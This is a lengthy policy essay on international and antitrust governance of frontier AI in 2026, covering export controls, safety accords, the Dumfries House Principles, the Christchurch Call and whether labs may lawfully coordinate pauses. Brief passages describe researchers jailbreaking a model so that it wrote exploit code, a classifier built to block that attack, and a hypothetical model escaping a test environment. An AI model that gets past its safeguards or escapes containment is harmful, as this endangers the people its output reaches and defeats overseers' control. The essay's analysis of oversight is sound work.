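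Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to a speaker in a House of Lords debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Britain's testing institute had examined both models before their release, a minister told the same debate, but this did not protect British users from the order.

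Other governments looked for a way round the restriction. At the opening dinner of the G7 summit on 15 June, several of them discussed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reported that on 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some trusted partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the organisations that regained access after that approval as American, so the first trusted partners did not include the allies who had asked for the scheme.

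The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). AI researchers normally use that word for a model that does what its developers or users intend. A foreign government that relies on the model may not share the US interests Lutnick meant. The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, is quoted in the same article as saying that partners should help design such controls rather than have them imposed.

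That would be difficult under the current American system. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that asks labs to give the US government access to their most capable models before any other trusted partner. The threshold that determines which models the order covers is classified, as RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out, so an ally cannot know in advance which releases Washington might hold up. Compliance is voluntary, but Mondaq's legal analysis *License To Model* describes the threat of immediate export controls behind the request. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

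In September the restrictions extended to Britain's testing institute. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute early access, and told it that no organisation outside the United States had received early access. Three weeks later the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with foreign testers until American officials had examined them. A US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so either the policy allowed exceptions or American officials had already examined that model.

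On 12 October, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would again test leading models before release. When a reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

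His caution applies equally to the Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed a month later. They can keep their promise to support common evaluation only as long as the US government allows it, though that condition is not in the text. The European Union is in a stronger position than Britain because its AI Act lets officials demand access to a model for evaluation. But if the EU required access and the US forbade it, the lab would have to break one side's rules or leave one of the markets.

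### Who checks the experts?

Officials usually know less about a model than the company that built it. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The model had then identified several software flaws and, for one of them, written code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted, gave the same task to eight other models, including its own older Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. It reported that all eight could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the government had shut off a product over help that was easy to get elsewhere.

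Governments can narrow this gap by consulting people with similar expertise but different interests. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the American testing institute, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. A statement from CAISI itself would be better evidence. Amazon's part is more encouraging, because its researchers documented the weakness even though the company is a large investor in Anthropic.

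Some of the decisions also require less technical knowledge than they seem to. To settle the dispute, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that spots and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Engineers can measure both effects, but deciding whether the extra security is worth the inconvenience is a political judgement, which a minister is as well placed to make as an engineer.

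The same dispute shows what can happen when labs write rules for themselves. Anthropic's draft standard, which it is preparing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, would score the severity of a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much capability it adds beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people can find it.

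These criteria are sensible, but the first would have helped Anthropic in June, since a jailbreak that adds nothing to what eight other models can do would get a low score. Scores would also fall as other models improve. A jailbreak that gives a novice hacking help available from only one restricted model would score high today. If free models offer the same help in two years, the same jailbreak would score low, even though an attack on a hospital would do as much damage as before. A lab can reasonably reply that blocking its own model would no longer prevent the attack, but an official responsible for hospitals might still want a scale that measures total harm.

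Keeping labs out of drafting the rules would leave the work to people who know less. It seems better to let labs draft and have someone else decide, much as drug regulators discuss trial designs with companies but decide on approval themselves. Anthropic has asked for regulation that codifies the rules and applies them equally to every frontier developer.

The Joint Commitment leaves more to the companies. According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, they agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. These meetings may raise questions of competition law. Each company can also choose its own auditor. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes this because it avoids a government licensing scheme. But letting companies choose also gives auditors a reason to please the clients who pay them.

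Governments can also capture the labs, which worries RUSI more, because without a common standard each lab has to negotiate alone. Early in 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company in that position can't easily refuse the next request, even if it is nominally voluntary. If every lab followed the same published rules on access, each would find it easier to tell an official that a request went too far.

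### Who gets a seat, and who can change their mind?

Hosts mostly invite large Western companies. Even the smaller firms at Évian came from G7 countries. This leaves out the developers of many models that people use, especially outside the West. RUSI reports that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, that Singapore's national AI programme builds on it, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. Kimi K2.7's success in Anthropic's test suggests this is also a safety problem, since an attacker who finds an American model blocked can try a Chinese one.

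Users and poorer countries have even less say. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN secretary-general's technology envoy, said developing countries feel intensely that they do not want to miss another industrial revolution. Cheney (2026) adds in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* that these countries could become testing grounds for systems whose standards they did not help set.

A short guest list is defensible because only a few labs build the most capable models and a small group reaches agreement faster. A host could keep the list fairly short by publishing a rule for invitations. Any developer whose model passed a set capability score or reached a set number of downloads would be invited, and user organisations would get some of the seats. A Chinese lab could still stay away, as DeepSeek and Moonshot did from the Security Council, but everyone would know that the lab,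 not the host, had made that choice.

Companies can also change course faster than most governments. Twitter had signed the Christchurch Call, a 2019 agreement between governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed about half of its staff within days. The following month, users posted footage of the massacre that had prompted the agreement, and Twitter removed it only after New Zealand's government alerted the company. Twitter was still a signatory, but its new owner had other priorities and it had fewer people to carry out the commitment.

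A company's promise is more likely to last if the chief executive needs someone else's approval to abandon it. The board committee in the Joint Commitment could provide that check at some companies. It would do less at Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the directors. Governments are not always more consistent than companies. The United States imposed the June order and lifted it within 18 days, without a vote in Congress. In its response to the order, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

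### Trade secrets and share prices

Much of what a government wants to know about a model is commercially secret, and some of it could affect a company's share price. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the month before the June order. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said some things were more important than "pre-IPO valuation".

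Suppose a publicly traded lab tells officials from nine governments that it will delay its next model by three months. Investors would probably expect lower revenue, so anyone who heard the news early could profit by selling shares. Some governments are investors themselves. Norway, which signed the Paris Call, owns shares in Microsoft and Nvidia through its sovereign wealth fund.

Confidentiality agreements and a ban on trading by participants would deal with most of this, but secrecy makes legislative oversight harder. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether Britain's testing institute had received early access to the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Narayan answered that the government did not give a running commentary on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Parliament could not tell from this answer whether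 the voluntary system covered every major lab.

The institute was more open later in the year. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra but had received no access to Mythos 5.1. Both models had already been released, and the letter revealed nothing about how they worked. A government could publish the same facts about every release without disclosing the weaknesses it found.

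### The Dumfries House Principles

In September 2026 King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his charity's headquarters in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that brings together American and European leaders, then ran confidential discussions and drafted the ten Dumfries House Principles. It published them on 4 December, according to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), and the King held a reception for the participants at Buckingham Palace.

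The King has no regulatory power, which may have made his invitation easier to accept. According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI also credits the palace's prestige and Britain's position outside the US-China contest.

The principles fall roughly into seven subjects.

| Subject | Position |
|---|---|
| Purpose | AI is an engine of human progress and must serve people and the environment |
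| Design | AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design |
| Human control | People must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny someone care or liberty, and their approval must be more than a formality |
| Frontier risks | Developers should be prudent and address possible existential risks; red lines on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems need international agreement |
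| Power | Technical power gives nobody a right to govern |
| Fairness | Society should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly |
| Work and education | AI should create more fulfilling work and wider opportunities to learn |

Most of these would be hard for a company to break, because nobody has defined a test for "honest by design" or a fair share of the benefits. The human-control principle is more demanding. A hospital would clearly violate it by letting software refuse treatment while a doctor approved every refusal without reading it. The red lines are also fairly specific, but the drafters left states to agree on them.

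Reports conflict on whether any company signed, as KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* notes. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none has formally signed, and that royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the draft and attending the reception. The royal sources' account is probably right, since the palace would have had good reason to announce any signatures.

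If so, the labs co-wrote the principles but did not sign them, so they can take credit for the text without having made a promise that a regulator or customer could hold them to. The principles include no reporting requirement or penalty, and Ditchley said it did not aim to prescribe a regulatory system. The contributing companies that Ditchley named (Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon) are all American-owned, so the US government could interrupt their cooperation with Britain on this work.

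The September meeting may matter more than the text. When Narayan announced in October that Britain's testing institute would keep its early access, he credited the King's gathering with starting the conversations between ministers and executives that made it possible. He had also lobbied for the change, so it's hard to know how much the meeting contributed. Burnham hopes leaders will ratify his planned G20 agreement in Manchester in November 2027, and the principles could give his negotiators wording that the companies have already accepted.

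### The Christchurch Call

Governments and technology companies had already run a body of this kind, the Christchurch Call, for five years. On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. Two months later Jacinda Ardern, New Zealand's prime minister, and President Macron launched the Call in Paris, with the support of 17 countries, the European Commission and eight online services. The United States initially declined to join, citing free speech, but joined in 2021 under a new president.

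The Christchurch Call had no treaty, and its commitments were voluntary. It listed separately what governments would do, what companies would do and what they would do together. Small teams of officials in New Zealand and France organised the work between leaders' meetings, and a network of civil-society groups advised on it and criticised it. When Jacinda Ardern left office as New Zealand's prime minister in 2023, she stayed on as the country's unpaid envoy for the Call. OpenAI and Anthropic joined later that year.

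Its most useful product was a set of arrangements for the first hours after an attack. The companies turned the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry group four of them had founded in 2017, into an independent organisation with its own staff. Members share hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let one company recognise a video another has already identified. Governments and companies also agreed on whom to contact in a crisis and what to tell them.

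When a gunman in Buffalo, New York, broadcast his attack in May 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut him off within two minutes of the first shots, whereas Facebook had learned of the Christchurch broadcast only after it ended. The Call may not fully explain the faster response, because companies had other reasons to improve their moderation. Copies of the Buffalo video also drew millions of views on less careful sites, including some outside the industry group.

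Frontier AI is a harder subject for a body like the Christchurch Call. Nearly all the participants wanted the Christchurch video removed, a computer could recognise exact copies of it, and a company lost almost no revenue by deleting them. Labs and governments still disagree about which AI capabilities are dangerous, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed, and a lab can lose customers by delaying a model. The crisis contacts would transfer to AI more easily than the content rules. So would the practice of paying a few officials to follow up on promises, a role that nobody fills at the Paris Call.

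In May 2024 New Zealand and France announced that a new charity, the Christchurch Call Foundation, would take over coordinating the Call. New Zealand's newly elected government was cutting public spending and stopped funding the work. Ardern became the foundation's patron, and Paul Ash, the official who had led the work, became its chief executive. A foundation can survive a change of government and raise money anywhere. But its donors were to include technology companies, so the people who check whether companies keep their promises now have to ask some of them for money.

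## May rival labs coordinate on safety without breaking competition law?

The companies in the Christchurch Call could share digital fingerprints of a terrorist's video with little legal risk, because they weren't competing to show it. AI labs compete to release better models, so if they agree to delay releases, they may break competition law, even if all of them are sincerely worried about safety.

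Suppose two labs each plan to release a new model in March. A lab that delays alone may lose customers to the other, but if both agree to wait until September, neither does, and subscribers pay for the older models for six more months. Competition law (called antitrust law in the US) exists to prevent such agreements, because competition pushes companies to improve their products. Competition also pushes labs to rush their safety work, so labs that agree to slow down are deliberately weakening the competition that the law protects.

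### The American and European tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds of agreement, including those that fix prices or limit output, are illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons.

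A joint pause closely resembles an agreement to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal scholar Felstead (2026) calls it possibly the most valuable safety measure open to the industry and also the one most likely to raise antitrust problems. Safety may not work as a defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 an association of engineers told the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

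A lab's risk of breaking competition law depends on how it pauses development. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed four versions of a scheme in which labs stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead (2025) assessed each version in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
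| Voluntary pause | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Labs sign a contract to report failed tests to one another and pause similar work | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Shared auditor | Each lab hires the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one lab's model fails | Lower, but one lab's failure still holds back the others |
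| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None under antitrust law, because the labs are obeying an order |

A voluntary pause is the safest version in court but probably the least useful, because a lab that pauses alone has no assurance that its rivals will do the same. A lasting pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating. Felstead points out that these features would also prove to a judge that the labs had an agreement. Quick detection made promises easier to keep in the repeated game between two governments, but between two companies the arrangements for it would be evidence for the plaintiff.

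Sharing safety methods or incident reports is much easier to defend. It can help each company make a better product, and each still decides when to release it. A court would view a joint promise to slow development very differently from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable, a contrast drawn in *AI Pacing Agreements* by the American law firm Holland & Knight.

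Sharing information can still create risks under competition law if it helps rivals predict one another's commercial plans. A lab could tell its competitors that a model had escaped from a test environment and explain how, but it would be unwise to add that the model was due for release in May at a higher price.

European law has a different structure. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty on competition and other policies prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition, and it specifically mentions limits on technical development. Companies can escape the prohibition if they meet four conditions:

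- the agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress;
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit;
- the restrictions are indispensable to achieving it;
- substantial competition remains.

EU law gives labs somewhat more room to argue than the American per se rule does, because even a serious restriction can in principle qualify for an exemption. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement in which the makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe stopped producing the least energy-efficient ones. But in 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement among labs on a minimum level of safety would be closer to the washing-machine agreement, but labs that agreed to limit how quickly their models improve would have to explain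 why their agreement was not more like the carmakers'.

### Ways to get permission

A lab that wants to talk to its rivals has several ways to reduce the risk in the United States.

| Route | What the lab gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A statute that exempts safety talks | Protection from antitrust suits over the exchanges it covers | A Congress willing to pass it |
| A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A legal defence for companies carrying out a plan that the government has approved | A government willing to organise the plan for national defence |
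| A filing under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and damages limited to the actual loss instead of three times that amount | Cover for any agreement to restrict products |
| A business review letter from the Justice Department | A statement of whether the department currently intends to sue | Protection if the department changes its mind, or if someone else sues |

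In 2015, Congress allowed companies to exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for frontier AI risks. During the pandemic, US officials used the Defense Production Act to bring medical suppliers together to coordinate the distribution of scarce equipment. Using that act for AI safety would come closest to having governments supervise the talks themselves.

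The research act would suit joint tests of AI models, and a group that writes technical standards can use it too. But it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of a product. Felstead suggests that Congress could add an exception for a pause that is temporary, transparent and open to review.

A business review letter is quicker because it needs no new law, but the Justice Department can decline to state its enforcement intentions. The labs would then have drawn attention to their plan and gained nothing. General guidance would help, but the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry into possible new guidelines, according to American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*.

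### Amodei asks for a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing the development of frontier AI in three steps (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). First, each company would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

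Only the second step raises a serious antitrust problem. According to Holland & Knight, it could include checkpoints where a model with a certain capability must pass certain safety tests before development continues. Labs could also limit the computing power they use for training or the extent to which AI systems improve other AI systems. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult. He wanted the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations (quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

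A waiver in the ordinary sense would be hard to obtain. American agencies can decide not to sue, but they have no general power to exempt a company from suits by customers or state attorneys general. To get that exemption, Amodei would need a new law from Congress or an existing statute such as the Defense Production Act.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. Chris Lehane, his policy chief, then said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been discussing safety for several weeks. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Lehane also said they did not need a waiver to work together. The two companies may both have been right, because they could have meant different conversations. Engineers run little legal risk by comparing ways to contain an agent, but an agreement to limit computing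 power would need far more legal protection.

The waiver had critics on both left and right. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), in the liberal magazine Washington Monthly, calls the request a ruse. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that a slowdown would help Anthropic and other established companies because newcomers could not afford to comply with the extra rules. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms raised similar doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. President Trump rejected the concern behind the request, calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax.

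The cost argument applies more to new regulation than to a waiver, which would not by itself require small companies to do anything. But large labs could use the protected talks to write standards that regulators later impose on everyone. A waiver that required the labs to publish their proposals and let smaller companies attend would address much of this objection.

### The lawsuit over the slowdown

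Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in the Northern District of California. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow improvements to their competing products. They want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide, and they seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial, as Stan reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

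The plaintiffs do not deny that AI is dangerous, and they accept that each company may slow down on its own, but they object to the companies agreeing to do so together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. That statement asked for government support for a global effort, which is different from a private pact.

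The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and they describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They also cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. If courts accept that reasoning, a cautious lab may be less willing to ask the government for advice.

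Making a proposal in public does not protect a company from antitrust law. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, of using a call with investors to invite its only major rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. But the FTC has its own power to act against an invitation alone, while the subscribers are suing under the Sherman Act and must show that the labs reached an agreement.

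Plaintiffs may find it difficult to show that the labs agreed to restrict competition. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, similar behavior by competitors is not enough, because each may have had its own reasons. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, but letting an evaluator into the building does not limit what a company sells. Executives' general agreement that progress should be slower helps the plaintiffs more, but it doesn't specify which model any lab would delay or for how long.

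The case could still be expensive for the labs. If a judge lets it proceed, the plaintiffs can ask for records of the private talks that Lehane described. There appears to have been no ruling by early December, which is unsurprising for a class action less than three months old.

Amodei has since put more weight on measures that carry less antitrust risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves and a slower pace of development. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A law would bind every lab, and Anthropic chose the delay without any agreement with its rivals. But the law does not yet exist, and a rival can use the delay to catch up.

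### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord begins by stating that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then lists four commitments: internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls are the most detailed. They must monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and they cover cyber-security, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.

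Chief executives signed for five of the six companies, including Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed instead of Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

These four commitments create little antitrust risk because a company can carry out each one alone. None requires it to delay a model or tell a rival when it plans to release one. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* objects that all six signatories already did most of what the commitments require and had publicly asked for stricter rules than these. The criticism seems fair for several of the labs, though it is less clear that Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, had equivalent controls on its own models.

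The signatories' only joint activity is their regular meetings on safety standards. The Accord gives these meetings political cover but no legal protection, because a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary statement. A company also cannot argue that the government forced it to cooperate, because the commitments are voluntary.

In 1940 the Supreme Court considered a case in which American oil companies had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The companies pointed out that federal officials had known about the programme and encouraged it. The court held that the officials' approval gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. A lab that defended a slowdown by pointing to Trump's signature would face the same problem.

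The Justice Department would probably be reluctant to prosecute companies for meetings that the president had requested. But a state attorney general or a group of subscribers could sue. The companies could reduce this risk by discussing only technical standards, inviting lawyers to the meetings and filing under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act.

The political protection the companies gained by signing the Accord also has limits. AI Central reports that the FTC disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September, the day after the signing. The investigation concerns disclosure and the containment of AI agents, not competition.

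### Trump's task force

Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Task Force, which is responsible for following up the Accord. Reuters lists their main roles.

| Official | Usual job | Role in the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Leads the working group on carrying out the Accord, with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross |
| Emil Michael | Technology chief at the Defense Department | Chairs the committee on reporting and response |
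| Scott Kupor | Director of the federal personnel office | Chairs the committee on critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the FTC | Chairs the committee on enforcement and accountability |

Michael's work includes designing ways for labs to warn the government early about break-ins, jailbreaks and other problems. An official could then warn the other labs, so rivals would learn about the danger without discussing it among themselves. The government would also control what each company hears.

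Ferguson's role makes it harder for labs to rely on the task force for legal reassurance. He heads the FTC, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, and according to AI Central he has described the labs' safety campaign as an attempt to keep out competitors. He could help by asking the agency to explain which safety talks it considers lawful. Without such guidance, a company that described its discussions to the task force might be giving a sceptical regulator evidence to use against it.

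The Accord's deadlines come from a meeting between members of the task force and the six companies on 3 December. Each company must form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place by 31 December. CNA (2026) quotes the White House as saying only that companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. These deadlines all apply to steps within each company, so the standards that the companies are supposed to develop together still have no published deadline.

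The task force has a 120-day term. Unless Trump extends it, the term will end by early April 2027, perhaps before the new auditors report anything.

### What the labs have built themselves

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on safety together. The forum announced plans for a charter, an executive board and an outside advisory board in its founding statement. Amazon and Meta had joined by 2025, but xAI had not.

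The Forum's work includes research on testing models, on managing biological and cyber risks, and on safety frameworks, which are the rules each lab publishes for deciding when a model is too risky to release. It also runs a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced that member companies had agreed to share information voluntarily about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum has published few details of how the agreement works, as Felstead notes, so outsiders cannot tell how often members use it or whether they share anything they would rather keep private.

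Labs can also test one another's models directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A competitor may notice problems that a company misses, because it uses different tests and has no reason to be lenient. The main weakness was that customers were already using the models. A new agreement that covered unreleased models would be more useful but harder to defend under competition law, because the testers would learn what their rival was about to sell and could often guess when. The companies could reduce this risk by keeping testers away from product teams, or by having an independent evaluator run both sets of tests.

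Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). In July, Demis Hassabis had proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA that would have included the government. After that plan stalled, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff that the companies would have to proceed without relying on Washington to lead.

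Leaving the government out makes the body easier to start but removes its best legal protection. FINRA works under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and this kind of supervision mattered in two Supreme Court antitrust cases about the New York Stock Exchange. In 1963 the court let a broker sue after the exchange cut off his telephone links to its members, partly because the SEC had no power to review that decision. In 1975 it protected the exchange's fixed commission rates from an antitrust suit because the SEC supervised them. The new authority would be more like the exchange in the 1963 case, because no public agency would review its decisions.

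Companies can also use standard-setting to exclude a rival. In 1980 American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards association to keep plastic conduit out of an influential building code. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court refused to grant the steel makers antitrust immunity. Companies that publish their models' weights could make a similar complaint if three labs that mostly sell access to closed models wrote a standard that open models could not meet. The authority would be easier to defend if its members included companies that publish weights, and if it published its evidence and left each lab to decide when to release a model.

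### Clearance in one country does not bind another

A frontier model usually goes on sale in many countries at once, so an agreement between labs can affect competition in all of them. Even if Congress gave Amodei the exemption he wanted, European officials could still investigate the agreement's effects in Europe. Since 2004, companies there have generally had to judge for themselves whether they meet the four conditions for exemption in Article 101. Constantin's observation that labs seeking a similar waiver in Europe have nobody to ask is therefore nearly right, although the Commission can publish an informal guidance letter on a new question.

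The European Court of Justice faced this conflict in 1988, after the European Commission fined foreign wood pulp producers for coordinating prices. Some of the American exporters belonged to an association that US law exempted from antitrust rules, and they argued that Europe should therefore not penalize them. The court disagreed because American law had allowed the companies to cooperate but had not required them to. It cleared the association itself for a different reason.

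A safety waiver would probably have the same weakness, since it would permit labs to coordinate but not require them to. A US law that required a pause would give them a better argument in Europe, but that might not be enough if their agreement went further than the law required.

Britain and China also enforce their own competition laws. China's regulator has investigated Nvidia, one of the Accord's six signatories, over an earlier acquisition, while China and the United States were arguing about chips and trade. An American lab that sells little in China has less to fear from its regulator than Nvidia does. Chinese state media has criticised Amodei's proposal as a club that excludes China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

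The labs could show the same draft agreement to the competition authorities in Washington, Brussels and London before signing it. Britain's authority already gives informal advice to companies that want to cooperate on environmental goals, and it could do the same for AI safety. But if any of the three expressed doubts, a lab's lawyers would probably advise against signing.

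## What do diplomatic contact groups show?

Competition law restrains companies, but governments can coordinate with one another without breaking it. They have often used small, self-selected contact groups when a formal organisation was too slow or too divided to handle a crisis. Whitfield's handbook for peace mediators, *Working with Groups of Friends* (2010), counts four contact groups and similar bodies in 1990 and more than thirty in 2009.

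Four cases are especially useful for thinking about AI. The last of them, on Somali piracy, gave shipowners and insurers a place beside governments.

| Group | First participants | Who led | How they divided the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Contact Group on Namibia, 1977 | The United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Canada | No formal chair; the American diplomat Donald McHenry led the envoys | Envoys negotiated, and foreign ministers stepped in at difficult moments |
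| Contact Group on the former Yugoslavia, 1994 | The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany; Italy joined later | No permanent chair | Senior diplomats drafted maps and terms for ministers to approve |
| Proliferation Security Initiative, 2003 | The United States and ten allies | No chair; the United States did much of the organising | Military and legal experts planned exercises, and each state acted under its own laws |
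| Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia, 2009 | 24 governments and five international organisations | A different volunteer country at each full meeting | Working groups, each run by one country |

### Namibia and the former Yugoslavia

South Africa had ruled Namibia since the First World War and stayed after the UN General Assembly ended its mandate in 1966. By 1977 African governments wanted the Security Council to impose economic sanctions. The five Western countries then on the Council had large business interests in South Africa and did not want to vote for sanctions, but a veto would have damaged their relations with the rest of Africa. They offered to negotiate Namibia's independence instead. *Ad hoc multilateral diplomacy* (Karns, 1987) describes them as a mediating team that worked close to the UN without a direct link to it.

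Their envoys talked to both South Africa and SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement. The US Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations* records a meeting at which SWAPO's president, Sam Nujoma, refused to accept fewer than 5,000 UN soldiers. The five produced a plan for UN-supervised elections, which the Security Council approved in Resolution 435 in September 1978.

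South Africa then backed out. US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance led a delegation there and threatened UN sanctions, but the Western powers soon promised to veto them, according to South African History Online's *US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance travels to South Africa*.

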